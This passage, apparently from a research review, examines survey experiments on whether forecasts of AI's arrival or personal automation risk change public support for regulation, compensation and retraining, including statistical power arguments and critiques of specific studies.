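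Support for the reform averaged 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was 0.10 higher when respondents read that the crisis was 5 years away than when they read that it was 40 years away. This moderate effect is about as large as the difference associated with having a college degree. It might have been larger if respondents had fully believed what they read. Jacobs and Matthews asked them afterwards how soon the system would run into trouble, and the median answer was 6 years among those who had read "5" and only 20 years among those who had read "40".

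The respondents did not behave like the worker in the present-value model. For some of them, the benefits of the reform stayed the same size at every date, so the annual return on the money they gave up fell from about 15% to about 2% as the crisis moved from 5 years away to 40. For others, the benefits grew with the delay to keep the return constant. The effect of timing did not detectably differ between the two groups, so people seem to have noticed the date without working out what it implied for the return.

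Jacobs and Matthews think people discount distant benefits mainly because they doubt the benefits will arrive. A reform whose benefits are 40 years away depends on every government until then leaving the money alone. Among respondents who thought the government wastes a lot of tax money, willingness to pay for the reform was 18 points higher on a 100-point scale when the crisis was near. Among those with more trust, the date made no detectable difference.

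This result deserves some caution because only one of the three questions about trust produced it, and a search through enough subgroups will sometimes turn up a pattern by chance. The 18-point figure also comes from respondents who had read no reassurance that the reform would work. But *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012), which also drew on a second wave of interviews, again traced much of the discounting to uncertainty and found little evidence of impatience. In Finland, however, researchers found that political trust made no difference to how people weighed delays.

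Uncertainty about whether a promise will be kept can look like impatience. Suppose a worker thinks that in each four-year term there is a 10% chance that the government will abandon its promise to compensate people who lose their jobs to AI. The promise then has a 90% chance of surviving one term and a 59% chance of surviving five. Even if she is perfectly patient, a promise of compensation for losing her job in 20 years is worth only about two-thirds as much to her as the same promise for losing it in four. According to *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys*, standard survey measures tend to mix up impatience with this kind of uncertainty.

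The distinction matters because governments can reduce doubt. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) reports that Americans are more willing to pay higher taxes for long-term investments when the law reserves the money for that purpose in a trust fund. They are also much more willing to pay fuel taxes for infrastructure when their local government oversees the project than when Congress does. A fund that the government could spend only on workers displaced by AI might similarly win over people who expect automation to come late and don't trust politicians to remember them.

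These findings give a reason to expect the date to matter for AI regulation even among workers who are neither impatient nor close to retirement, because a rule has fewer elections to survive if AI arrives soon. But in the 2008 experiment, timing mattered most when Jacobs and Matthews asked whether people were willing to pay the costs of the reform. Respondents may therefore be less sensitive to the date when a survey asks about AI regulation without mentioning costs. Experiments that vary AI forecasts, like Menon and Zhang's, could find smaller effects for this reason if their policy questions don't mention costs.

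### Age and years to retirement

*Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2024) reports that neither Jacobs and Matthews nor later research found older people to be more sensitive to a policy's timing than younger people. Older people should be more sensitive if people discount distant policies because they expect to be retired or dead by then.

Barnfield also tested the idea more directly by asking 2,405 people in the UK to choose between pairs of policies that would save lives. The policies differed in cost, lives saved and, for about half of the respondents, how many years their benefits would take to arrive. People of all ages preferred earlier benefits, but their preferences did not change sharply around the time they could expect to die. Among people aged 55 and over, the chance of choosing a policy fell by 10 percentage points when the delay rose from 10 to 30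 years, by 9 points when it rose from 30 to 50, and by 8 points when it rose from 65 to 100, even though almost none of them would be alive after 65 years. Parents and people without children answered in much the same way.

This is fairly strong evidence that people don't judge public policies by whether they will live to benefit. It is weaker evidence about automation, where the loss can fall on the respondent, and Barnfield suggests that people's own lifespans might matter more for policies that affect them directly. Even then, self-interest may not matter much. Jacobs and Matthews note that voters generally respond more to how they think the national economy is doing than to their own finances. A worker who is concerned mainly about the national economy has no reason to base her view of AI on when she will retire.

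Research on automation itself offers more evidence on how worry changes with age than on how policy preferences do. Gallego and colleagues surveyed 3,100 working-age people in Spain in 2018 and asked roughly a third of them how technology would affect their job opportunities over the next five years. Concern rose with age, peaked at ages 55 to 59, and then fell slightly as retirement approached.

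The present-value model predicts the fall near retirement but not the rise before it, because the model assumes that every displaced worker suffers the same yearly loss until she retires. But older workers may find it harder to get another job. Suppose that automation arrives in three years, and that a young worker loses $20,000 and then finds a job that pays as well as the old one. Her loss is worth about $17,000 today. If a worker ten years from retirement never recovers her old pay, her loss is worth about $102,000 today.

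Gallup's 2026 figures for the United States show the opposite pattern, with younger workers more worried than older ones. The surveys differed in their questions and countries, and AI changed a great deal between them. Age seems to have no fixed relationship with worry about automation, so it is a poor substitute for asking workers when they plan to retire and when they expect to be replaced.

Some evidence suggests that retirement affects what workers want from government. According to the University of Konstanz, Marius Busemeyer and Tobias Tober surveyed more than 25,000 people in 24 countries about technology and social policy. They explain an age pattern in their results by noting that retraining is worth less to people about to retire, and that older people increasingly choose to leave the labour market. This fits the model, though age is again only a rough guide to when someone will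 stop working.

The behaviour of older workers in Finland also fits the model. Yashiro, Kyyrä and colleagues (2022), in *Promoting longer working lives in the digital era*, found that a high risk of automation discouraged older workers from staying in employment, and that generous unemployment benefits for people aged 59 and over had become a path into retirement. Raising that age limit made workers at high risk of automation more likely to stay in work. Like the older worker in the model, these workers could rely on temporary compensation until they drew a pension. But their choices show how they used an existing policy, and they might not have voted for a more generous one.

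## What happens when people are told that AI will arrive sooner

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* predicts that policymakers will see more support for AI laws if Americans expect human-level AI within five years. The most direct way to test this is to tell people different dates for AI's arrival and compare their policy views. Menon and Zhang's experiment appears to be the only published one that does this.

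### Three dates and a control group

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics would bring "transformative AI", able to replace people in a wide range of occupations, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group read no timeline.

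Respondents then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated how worried they were about losing their job and how much they supported a universal basic income, limits on automation, funding for retraining and more funding for AI research. Of these policies, only limits on automation are restrictive regulation, so the experiment has one main measure of support for regulation. That measure concerns automation in general rather than rules for developers of frontier models.

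According to the abstract UC Merced published, shorter timelines generally did not make respondents more concerned about job loss or more supportive of a basic income, limits on automation or retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those respondents were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but did not differ in their policy preferences.

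UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is confusing on this point. It states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, which contradicts the abstract. But it also states, in agreement with the abstract, that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than people who read about distant ones, and that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The best reading is that a forecast of any date made people a little more worried than no forecast, and that a nearer date did not add to the worry.

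Oddly, 2060 was the date that raised worry. A 40-year-old who believed it would expect transformative AI at 76, when she would probably have no job to lose. The result looks odder still in ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, which describes the worry as being about job loss within the next decade. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more credible than the earlier dates. People may instead have reacted to the subject and barely noticed the year, as may also have happened when Zhang and Dafoe varied the time frame in their 2018 survey.

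There may also be nothing to explain, because one significant result out of three is what a small, equal effect would often produce.

### How small an effect the experiment could detect

Four equal groups of 2,440 people would have 610 members each. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. With two groups of n people, the smallest effect that meets this standard, measured in standard deviations, is

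smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With n = 610, the result is 0.16 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, this is a difference of 8 percentage points, such as 58% against 50%. Comparing all 1,830 people who read a forecast with the 610 who didn't could reliably detect a slightly smaller difference of 0.13 standard deviations.

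If all three forecasts raised worry by 0.10 standard deviations, each would have about a 40% chance of differing significantly from the control group, and the three combined would have a 57% chance. It would therefore be unsurprising if only one forecast had a significant effect on its own and the combined effect was also significant, which is much like what Menon and Zhang found. Showing that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 forecast would require a significant difference between those two groups, not just between one of them and the control group.

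The experiment was large enough to rule out big effects of the forecasts on policy views. If reading "2026" instead of "2060" had raised support for limits on automation by 15 points, Menon and Zhang would almost certainly have detected it. They could easily have missed a rise of 3 points, which might still matter in a close vote.

### The forecasts barely changed expected dates

The more serious problem is that respondents hardly changed their minds about when automation would come. According to UC Merced's press release, they predicted that it might come somewhat sooner, but their views on when job losses would occur did not change meaningfully.

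To estimate the effect of expecting automation sooner, researchers would have to divide one difference by another:

effect of expected date on policy support = difference in policy support between groups ÷ difference in expected date between groups

Suppose support for limits on automation was 1 point higher among people who read "2026" than among those who read "2060", with a margin of error of 5.6 points. The true difference would then plausibly lie between −4.6 and +6.6 points. If the first group expected automation ten years earlier than the second, this would be the range for the effect of a ten-year change in expectations, and it would exclude a large effect. But if the first group expected automation only one year earlier, the range for a ten-year change would be ten times as wide, from −46 to +66 points, and would exclude almost nothing.

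The division also assumes that the text affects policy views only by changing the expected date. This is fairly plausible when comparing people who read "2026" with people who read "2060", since the texts were otherwise alike. It is much less plausible when comparing either group with the control group, because reading about nurses and software engineers losing their jobs could itself affect someone's views.

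Other evidence suggests that reading a sentence or two about a forecast changes people's views very little. For *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (2025), Aoki, Park and colleagues surveyed full-time employees in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. They told some employees that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and told others the estimate was 47%. They asked what share of jobs AI would replace within one, five and ten years, both before and after giving the figure, to measure how much each person's answers changed.

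On average, American workers closed only 7% of the gap between their ten-year estimates and the figure they had read. Someone who had expected AI to replace 27% of jobs within ten years and then read "47%" would, on average, have raised their estimate by 1.4 points. For one-year estimates, Americans closed only 2% of the gap. Nearly half didn't change their ten-year estimate, and about a fifth moved their one-year estimate away from the figure. People who were confident in their first answer tended to change it less.

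The Japanese results show how dividing by such a small change can produce an implausible estimate. Among Japanese respondents, 75% of those who read "47%" were willing to use generative AI at work, compared with 70% of those who read "14%". The figures they read are 33 points apart, but Japanese workers moved their one-year estimates by only 3% of that gap, so the groups' expectations differed by about 1 point. Dividing the 5-point difference in willingness by 1 suggests that each extra point of expected job replacement makes people 5 points more willing to use AI. Aoki and colleagues get 4.9 from a fuller model. At that rate, someone who raised their one-year estimate by ten points would become 49 points more willing, which is hard to believe. The text also changed ten-year estimates, by about 3.6 points using the same calculation, and dividing by that figure gives an effect of only 1.4.

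### What a sincere change of mind might do

Jacobs and Matthews's experiment on Social Security gives a rough idea of what Menon and Zhang would have found if people had believed the forecasts. Its nearest and most distant dates were about as far apart as 2026 and 2060. Between those two dates, the median respondent's expectation differed by 14 years, and support differed by 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale. If the standard deviation of support was 0.3, a reasonable guess, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations. Menon and Zhang's experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size.

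Suppose instead that people respond to AI dates as weakly as Americans responded to Aoki and colleagues' figures, moving their expectations by 7% of the gap. Texts with dates 34 years apart would then produce expectations about 2.4 years apart. If each year mattered as much as it did for Social Security, support for a policy would differ by 0.10 × 2.4/14, or about 0.017 on the same scale, which is 0.06 standard deviations. With 610 people in each group, Menon and Zhang would have had about a one-in-six chance of detecting this difference. An 80% chance would have required about 4,800 people in each group.

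This calculation borrows numbers from experiments on different subjects, so it is a rough estimate at best. But it shows that we should expect a null result even if the timing of AI mattered to people as much as the timing of a pension crisis. The experiment is good evidence that a short text with an early date won't increase support for limits on automation, but it is weak evidence about workers who really believe their jobs will last only three more years.

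### Why people might not have moved

Menon and Zhang favor the explanation that people responded weakly to the 2026 date because they didn't believe it. Disbelief would have been reasonable, since even the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* mostly gave much later dates. The median expert put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2100 at 80%. If it did arrive, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2039. The definition was demanding, though, and covered at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations.

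However, many Americans seem to expect advanced AI much sooner than these experts do. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49% of US adults surveyed thought expert-level AI would arrive within two years. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but other surveys also show that the public expects it sooner than experts do. People who already expected AI this soon would have found a forecast of 2026 easy to believe but learned nothing new from it.

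The same forecast could push people in opposite directions. Someone who expected transformative AI in 2030 might relax after reading "2060", while someone who had never thought it possible might start to worry. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found a broadly similar pattern in the United States and Germany when they gave randomly chosen respondents scientific information about how automation was likely to affect the labour market. The information reduced people's concerns on average, but it shifted what they wanted from government in opposite directions, depending on their earlier beliefs about the future of work. To find such a pattern in an experiment on timing, researchers would have to ask respondents for their expected date before showing them the forecast, as Aoki and colleagues did with the share of jobs.

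People can also believe a forecast about AI without changing their minds about their own jobs. A nurse might accept that AI will be able to do most of her work by 2030 and still expect hospitals to take another 20 years to adopt it. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of experts and the public found similar opinions. The texts gave a date for the technology, but a worker's losses depend on when her employer uses it to replace her.

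Menon and Zhang describe beliefs about automation as stubborn and remarkably stable. "Stubborn" fits their results, but a single survey can't show that beliefs are stable, and they acknowledge that they did not follow individuals over time. The rise in Gallup's figures since 2021 suggests that worry, at least, can change a good deal. Several years of news may change beliefs more than reading one paragraph does.

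It is less clear what kind of news matters. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), Engagious, a consultancy that tests political messages, first tried to persuade people to worry about catastrophic risks by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the next round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and this had a sizeable persuasive effect. The incident was also in the news between the two rounds, which may explain part of the effect, and catastrophic risk is a different subject from jobs. Still, the result fits the idea that people give more weight to things that have happened than to predictions.

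Distrust of government is another possible explanation. The Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans’ Skepticism of AI* (2026) describes Americans as having little trust in government oversight of AI. People who think limits on automation won't work have little reason to support them, even if they expect to be replaced soon.

But distrust can also make the date matter more, as it seems to have done in Jacobs and Matthews's experiment. Distrust therefore explains low support for a policy better than it explains why support doesn't change with the date. It would explain both only if people thought the policy would fail right away.

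Respondents who read in March 2024 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 might also have been discouraged, doubting that Congress could pass anything useful by then. If this were the main reason for the null result, the 2030 forecast should have raised support for limits more than the 2026 one, because it left time to pass a law. Menon and Zhang found no such pattern, although they could have missed a small difference.

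The most likely explanation seems to be that some people did not believe what they were told and others already agreed with it. That accounts for the failure to change their expected dates, which would have to happen before their views on policy could change in response. Distrust and lack of time could matter only for people whose expectations had changed, and there seem to have been few of them.

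### Climate change and other distant risks

Researchers who study climate change have long hoped that people would support stronger policies if the danger felt closer to them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which people who had lived through extreme weather reported stronger belief in climate change. But where people live is not random, so experience may not be the cause. Experiments that tried to reduce psychological distance have had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour. Menon and Zhang place their own null results in this literature.

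One reason for the inconsistency may be that people want different things when a danger is closer. A homeowner who realises that her street could flood within ten years may want a sea wall, cheaper insurance or a new house, because cutting emissions would do little for her by then. Similarly, a worker who expects automation soon may start looking for another job instead of hoping for a law.

Another possible reason is that most experiments don't make the danger feel much closer. Ashkinaze and colleagues tried a much stronger method than a paragraph of text. Their participants spent about six minutes writing a story about their own life after an imagined event, with an AI system that suggested details based on what they had said about themselves. In one experiment, 1,007 people took part, and the story was about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science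 funding. In the other, with 894 people, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the participant's daily life. The researchers compared these participants with people who read a ready-made story about the same issue, and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

| Issue and comparison group | Increase in how close the risk felt | Increase in policy support |
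|---|---|---|
| Science funding, ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security, ready-made story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security, unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

When people wrote about their own lives, both risks felt closer to them, by nearly the same amount. But compared with unrelated writing, this raised support for protecting satellites by 0.67 standard deviations and support for science funding by only 0.10. So making a risk feel closer can change people's policy views a lot or hardly at all.

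Familiarity with the issue may explain part of the difference. In the experiment on science funding, policy support rose by 0.21 to 0.32 standard deviations among people who said they knew little about the issue, and hardly at all among the rest. Some of the difference may also come from measurement, because the two experiments used different questions about policy support, and the satellite questions were designed to leave more room for support to shift.

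It is unclear which of the two issues automation resembles more. Americans have heard a great deal about AI and jobs, which makes science funding look like the better comparison, but they may still know little about automation. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI and automation, along with widespread pessimism about their effects on the labour market. People who are already pessimistic may have less room to become more so, however much they know.

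### Since 2024

The earliest date in Menon and Zhang's experiment, 2026, has now arrived without widespread displacement of American workers. Respondents who doubted that AI would replace most workers by then were right, even though AI can now do far more of their work than when they took the survey.

Workers now seem to think automation is close. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. If that risk stayed the same in each two-year period, the chance over ten years would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Few workers probably believe their risk is that high. The average could also be 20% if a third of workers said "50%" because they had no idea and the rest said "5%". The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026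 that 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

A replication would therefore need new dates and would survey a public whose experience of AI has changed. People might find a forecast of 2028 more credible now that they have seen AI improve so much, or less credible if they remember earlier forecasts of mass unemployment that didn't come true. The results from March 2024 can't settle which.

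Newer experiments mostly vary something other than when AI is predicted to arrive. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a study of 1,500 people who watch a video about technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated topic. One main outcome is an index of support for AI-specific regulation, which would make the study a better test of views on regulation than a single question about limits. With about 500 people per video, the study could reliably detect differences of about 0.18 standard deviations.

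*How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, by Haslberger, describes an experiment with 3,000 people each in the United States and Germany. It compares the effects of expert predictions with those of a simulated encounter with AI as a co-worker or competitor. Haslberger expects the predictions to have more influence on support for abstract goals, such as steering the technology, and the encounter to have more influence on support for concrete compensation. If that is right, forecasts may increase support for regulation more than support for unemployment benefits, at least among people who believe them.

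In *Anticipating AI*, Fossett (2026) and three co-investigators registered a study of beliefs about technological progress, which may come closer to the question of timing. They are keeping the design secret so that participants don't find out about it. But the study is about what people decide to learn, and someone who expects AI to arrive sooner could sign up for a course without wanting any new law.

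## What happens when the threat is made personal

Menon and Zhang gave people a date for AI's arrival and left them to work out what it meant for their own jobs. Other researchers have tried to change perceived automation risk more directly, some by telling workers about the risk in their occupation and others by having workers watch AI do their work or use it themselves.

These experiments can show whether a personal threat changes what workers want from government, but not whether expected timing does, because workers can think their risk is higher without expecting automation sooner.

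### Telling workers about the risk in their occupation

For *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one in March and April 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Respondents estimated how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots and AI within ten years. The average estimate was 35%, but 18% saw no risk and 38% put it above 50%.

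Younger workers saw more risk, with an average estimate of 41% at ages 24 to 28 and 32% at ages 49 to 54. Age mattered most among high earners. In the best-paid tenth of workers, those under 40 put their risk at nearly 50%, compared with less than 30% for older workers. People who hadn't finished high school gave an average of 56%, compared with 32% for graduates.

Policy views varied widely with perceived risk. People who saw no risk wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing their job wanted a rate of about a third. But as Golin and Rauh point out, workers who adapt slowly might both fear automation more and want a bigger welfare state, even if neither causes the other.

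They therefore ran an experiment in which half of the participants received no information. The other half saw a percentage for their own occupation beside the estimate they had just given, in red if higher than their estimate and in green if lower. This percentage was the average answer that workers in the same occupation had given to the same question in May 2020, so it measured what other workers believed rather than what machines could do. The text attributed it to people in similar jobs for half of those who saw it, and to a study by expert economists at the University of Oxford for the rest. Oxford economists had analysed the 2020 survey, but many participants probably thought they were reading an expert forecast.

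Golin and Rauh don't defend these averages as estimates of the real risk, and some must have come from very few people. At least one participant who had answered 0% saw a figure of 100%, which is a possible average only if everyone surveyed in that occupation said 100%. Across narrow occupations, the 2020 averages correlated at only 0.35 with those in the new survey. The experiment can still show how people respond to news of a higher risk, but the participants who got the worst news probably also tended to get the least reliable figures.

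People who start with high estimates mostly receive good news, and they also tend to favour redistribution already. Simply comparing people who got good news with people who got bad news would therefore be misleading. Golin and Rauh account for this by including each person's first estimate in their model, which is roughly

policy view = a + b × informed + c × own estimate + d × (figure shown − own estimate)

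plus controls for occupation, income, personality and other characteristics. The last term is zero for people who saw no figure. The number of most interest is d, the effect of seeing a figure 100 percentage points higher than one's own estimate.

An index of support for redistribution combined preferred taxes on income and robots with views on unemployment benefits, early retirement and a basic income. The estimated effect on this index was 0.22 standard deviations for a gap of 100 percentage points between the figure a worker had given and the one they then saw. That is the largest possible gap, so a more ordinary surprise would have a small effect. On this estimate, a worker who had said 20% and then saw 40% would become 0.04 standard deviations more supportive.

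The same model gives a value of 0.87 for c, so a 100-point difference in people's own estimates went with about four times as large a difference in policy views as 100 points of bad news did. People may have moved their estimates only a quarter of the way towards the figure they saw, or much of the correlation may come from other differences between worried and unworried people. A second estimate of the risk would help to separate these explanations, but Golin and Rauh's outcome measures don't include one.

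The Americans in Aoki and colleagues' experiment moved their ten-year estimates only 7% of the way toward the figure they read. If Golin and Rauh's participants had changed their beliefs as little, the results would imply that a real 100-point change in belief raises support for redistribution by about 3 standard deviations (0.22 / 0.07), which is hard to believe. People may change their estimates more when the figure is about their own occupation, or a red warning may affect their answers without changing what they expect.

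### Bad news and good news

Golin and Rauh also divided participants by how much better or worse the news was than they had expected. News that was worse than expected clearly changed some views, while news that was better than expected mostly did not.

| Figure compared with own estimate | Support for redistribution | Intention to join or stay in a union | Preferred monthly basic income |
|---|---|---|---|
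| 50 to 100 points higher | +0.34 standard deviations | +9.3 points | +77 log points |
| Up to 50 points higher | +0.12 standard deviations | +2.8 points | +24 log points |
| Lower | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Very bad news also raised the average income tax rate people wanted by 4 percentage points and made them 10 points more likely to see inequality as a problem.

The rise of 77 log points may reflect some people accepting the idea of a basic income, rather than everyone wanting one more than twice as large, as the figure literally implies. Logarithms exaggerate changes that start from zero. Golin and Rauh added one dollar to each answer before taking the logarithm, so a move from $0 to $500 a month counts as a rise of 622 log points. If one person in eight made that move and nobody else changed their answer, the average would rise by about 77.

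The news had no detectable effect on plans to retrain or change occupation. Support for government spending on adult training rose by nearly 10 points after very bad news and fell by about as much after very good news, although these changes weren't always statistically significant. Some workers seemed to want the government to pay for courses they didn't plan to take. Present bias could explain this pattern, but the pattern isn't universal. In an experiment by Lergetporer and co-authors, cited in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a paper on how employers plan for AI, workers underestimated how automatable their occupations were and changed their training intentions when they learned more.

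Golin and Rauh's results provide little evidence about support for regulation. The only restriction they asked about was a tax on the income robots generate, and 100 points of bad news raised the preferred rate by just 2.1 percentage points, with no clear pattern across the different sizes of surprise. Joining a union might lead to limits on automation later, but that depends on what the union bargains for. The experiment is better evidence that workers want compensation when they learn their jobs may be at risk.

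### Experiments in which policy views hardly moved

Baobao Zhang had earlier found less effect in *No Rage Against the Machines*, a series of studies that told people about automation risk in general or in their own job. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) write in *Rage Against the Machine?* that this information changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy preferences. Golin and Rauh more cautiously call Zhang's policy results inconclusive.

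Zhang's results may be closer to Golin and Rauh's than they look. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, the average participant saw a figure only 2.4 points higher than their own estimate, because some participants had guessed too low and others too high. Their model implies that receiving a figure had an average effect of only 0.06 standard deviations on support for redistribution. An experiment that compared informed and uninformed people without first asking for their estimates could easily miss an effect that small.

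*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) reports an experiment from August and September 2022 in which 2,977 Americans read a news story about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its workforce. In one version the company was replacing workers with machines, and the control version gave no reason for the layoffs. Mentioning machines changed support for retraining and financial help by less than 0.01 standard deviations, and support for taxing and regulating firms, tariffs, and limits on immigration by less than 0.04. The margins of error were about 0.08, so these results exclude all but small effects.

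Readers did not think losing a job to a machine was more unfair than losing it for an unstated reason. They were 4 points more likely than the control group (36%) to say firms are justified in replacing people with robots if they can get better work at lower cost. A firm that automates at least has a business reason, and some people in the control group may have imagined a worse one.

The story also failed to make the threat personal. People who read that machines caused the layoffs were more pessimistic about technology's effect on American workers, but not about its effect on their own jobs. Because both groups read about layoffs, the comparison shows only the effect of blaming machines for them. Mass layoffs might increase support for government help whatever their cause. About three-quarters of the control group already supported retraining and financial assistance, which left limited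 room for support to rise.

Wording may matter too. Ladreit asked about "regulating the ways in which firms operate", which is broad enough to include pollution and accounting. In a similar experiment that Ladreit cites, Wu found that a story about automation made people more likely to want restrictions on companies' use of new technology. But Wu's control group had not read about layoffs, so the layoffs themselves may explain some of the difference.

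In early 2019, *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) surveyed 5,147 workers and job seekers in the United States and Germany. One group read that digital technologies don't necessarily reduce employment, and that research on 17 countries had found no net job losses from industrial robots. Their worry about overall unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations. Another group read that robots had shifted employment from less qualified to more qualified workers. This had little effect, probably because about 90% of people already expected automation to affect workers unequally.

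People drew different conclusions from the reassuring text. Pessimists about technology became less worried about unemployment overall but wanted as much government intervention as before. Optimists and people with neutral views were more likely than pessimists to become less worried about their own job or about inequality. The optimists then wanted less intervention, while people with neutral views wanted slightly more. The reason for that increase isn't obvious, but some of them may have concluded that automation was manageable and that policies to manage it were therefore worth having.

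In both Ladreit's experiment and this one, some people changed their minds about jobs in general without changing what they wanted from government. This suggests that worry about jobs in general shapes policy views less than worry about one's own job. But Haslberger and colleagues, who studied people who used AI, conclude the opposite.

### Watching ChatGPT do one's own job

Workers who don't know what a 40% risk means can still judge whether software is doing their job well. *What if you see it?* (Gallego, 2026) describes an experiment with about 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the United States, in 98 occupations that AI is likely to affect. Some watched a video of ChatGPT performing the most common core task in their occupation. The video didn't tell viewers whether to feel worried or pleased.

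Workers who felt more threatened as a result became more supportive of AI regulation, taxes on automation, trade protection and codetermination, which gives employees a say in how their company is run. Workers who became more optimistic became less supportive of these policies. Both groups changed their views mainly on new policies aimed at AI, and less on traditional welfare policies. Gallego's experiment is therefore more direct evidence on regulation than Golin and Rauh's, although workers who support "AI regulation" could have in mind rules for employers or for AI developers.

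Such opposite reactions can cancel out in an average, so the researchers had to study the two groups separately. This is difficult because a worker who is worried after watching the video might have been just as worried without it, and nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. The researchers used principal stratification, which defines groups by how people would respond both with and without the video. Researchers who use this method have to infer each group's size and views, usually from people's other characteristics and from assumptions about how the video can affect them, so the estimates are less certain than a plain comparison between people who watched the video and people who didn't. Golin and Rauh avoid this problem because they knew how bad the news would be for each person before randomly choosing who would see it.

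### Using ChatGPT for half an hour

Haslberger and colleagues had people use AI themselves. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts, although most rarely or never used it. Everyone did three short tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

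Contrary to the researchers' prediction, using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their jobs or more hostile to AI. People who used it were no more likely to expect to lose their job within five years to technology or to someone with better technical skills. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial, both for people like themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it.

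People who had used ChatGPT supported government-provided training more strongly and placed themselves further to the left. Their support for unemployment benefits and government job guarantees also seemed to rise, though this was only borderline significant. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users felt safe themselves but recognised that others could lose out, and so wanted the government to help those people.

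This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after their original one had failed. It also fits some of the results poorly. Participants saw fewer drawbacks in AI, though people who had become more worried about others might be expected to see more. Haslberger and colleagues answer that people can think AI will produce enough wealth to compensate those who lose out. The shift to the left may also be smaller than it seems, because participants were asked about ideology after social policy, and some may have wanted their answers to be consistent.

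Men accounted for much of the change in policy views. Using ChatGPT raised men's support for unemployment benefits by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and lowered women's by about the same amount. The rise in support for training came entirely from men. Men were over-represented, so a more balanced sample might have shown a smaller average effect. The share who feared losing out to someone with better technical skills fell from 13% to 7% among women and rose from 8% to 10% among men.

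### Why regular users are more worried

Workers who use AI more tend to see it as a greater threat to their jobs. Hartley and colleagues found that American workers who used generative AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25%, compared with 18% for those who didn't use it. An extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an extra 3.2 points of perceived risk, even among workers in the same broad occupational group with similar demographics. Jacobs found a similar pattern, strongest in India, with a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in the perceived threat to people's own jobs.

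The type of task may explain why Haslberger and colleagues found no increase in fear, though the evidence is only correlational. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, nearly half of the less worried users had AI help with writing, compared with roughly a third of the more worried ones. The less worried were also more likely to use it for critical thinking and less likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. Hartley and colleagues think that people who use AI to draft and reason see it as a helper, while people who watch it do the main technical work of their job see that it could replace them.

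Participants in Haslberger and colleagues' study edited an email, judged arguments and read a difficult text. Most people occasionally do similar tasks at work, but few would call them the core of their job. Gallego's videos showed workers a task from their own occupation, which may be why some of those workers did feel threatened.

Half an hour is also a short time to learn what a tool can do, especially while finishing three tasks with it. ChatGPT in July 2023 was much less capable than current AI systems. Someone who tried it then and felt safe might react differently to a system that can work through a long assignment alone.

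### Working for an algorithm

Another experiment made AI personal by giving it the role of boss. In February 2023, researchers invited 2,375 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to answer a survey and then apply for further work. The researchers told some that an algorithm had decided whether they would get the better-paid of two tasks, and told others that a member of staff had. The outcome was in fact random, and everyone did essentially the same work.

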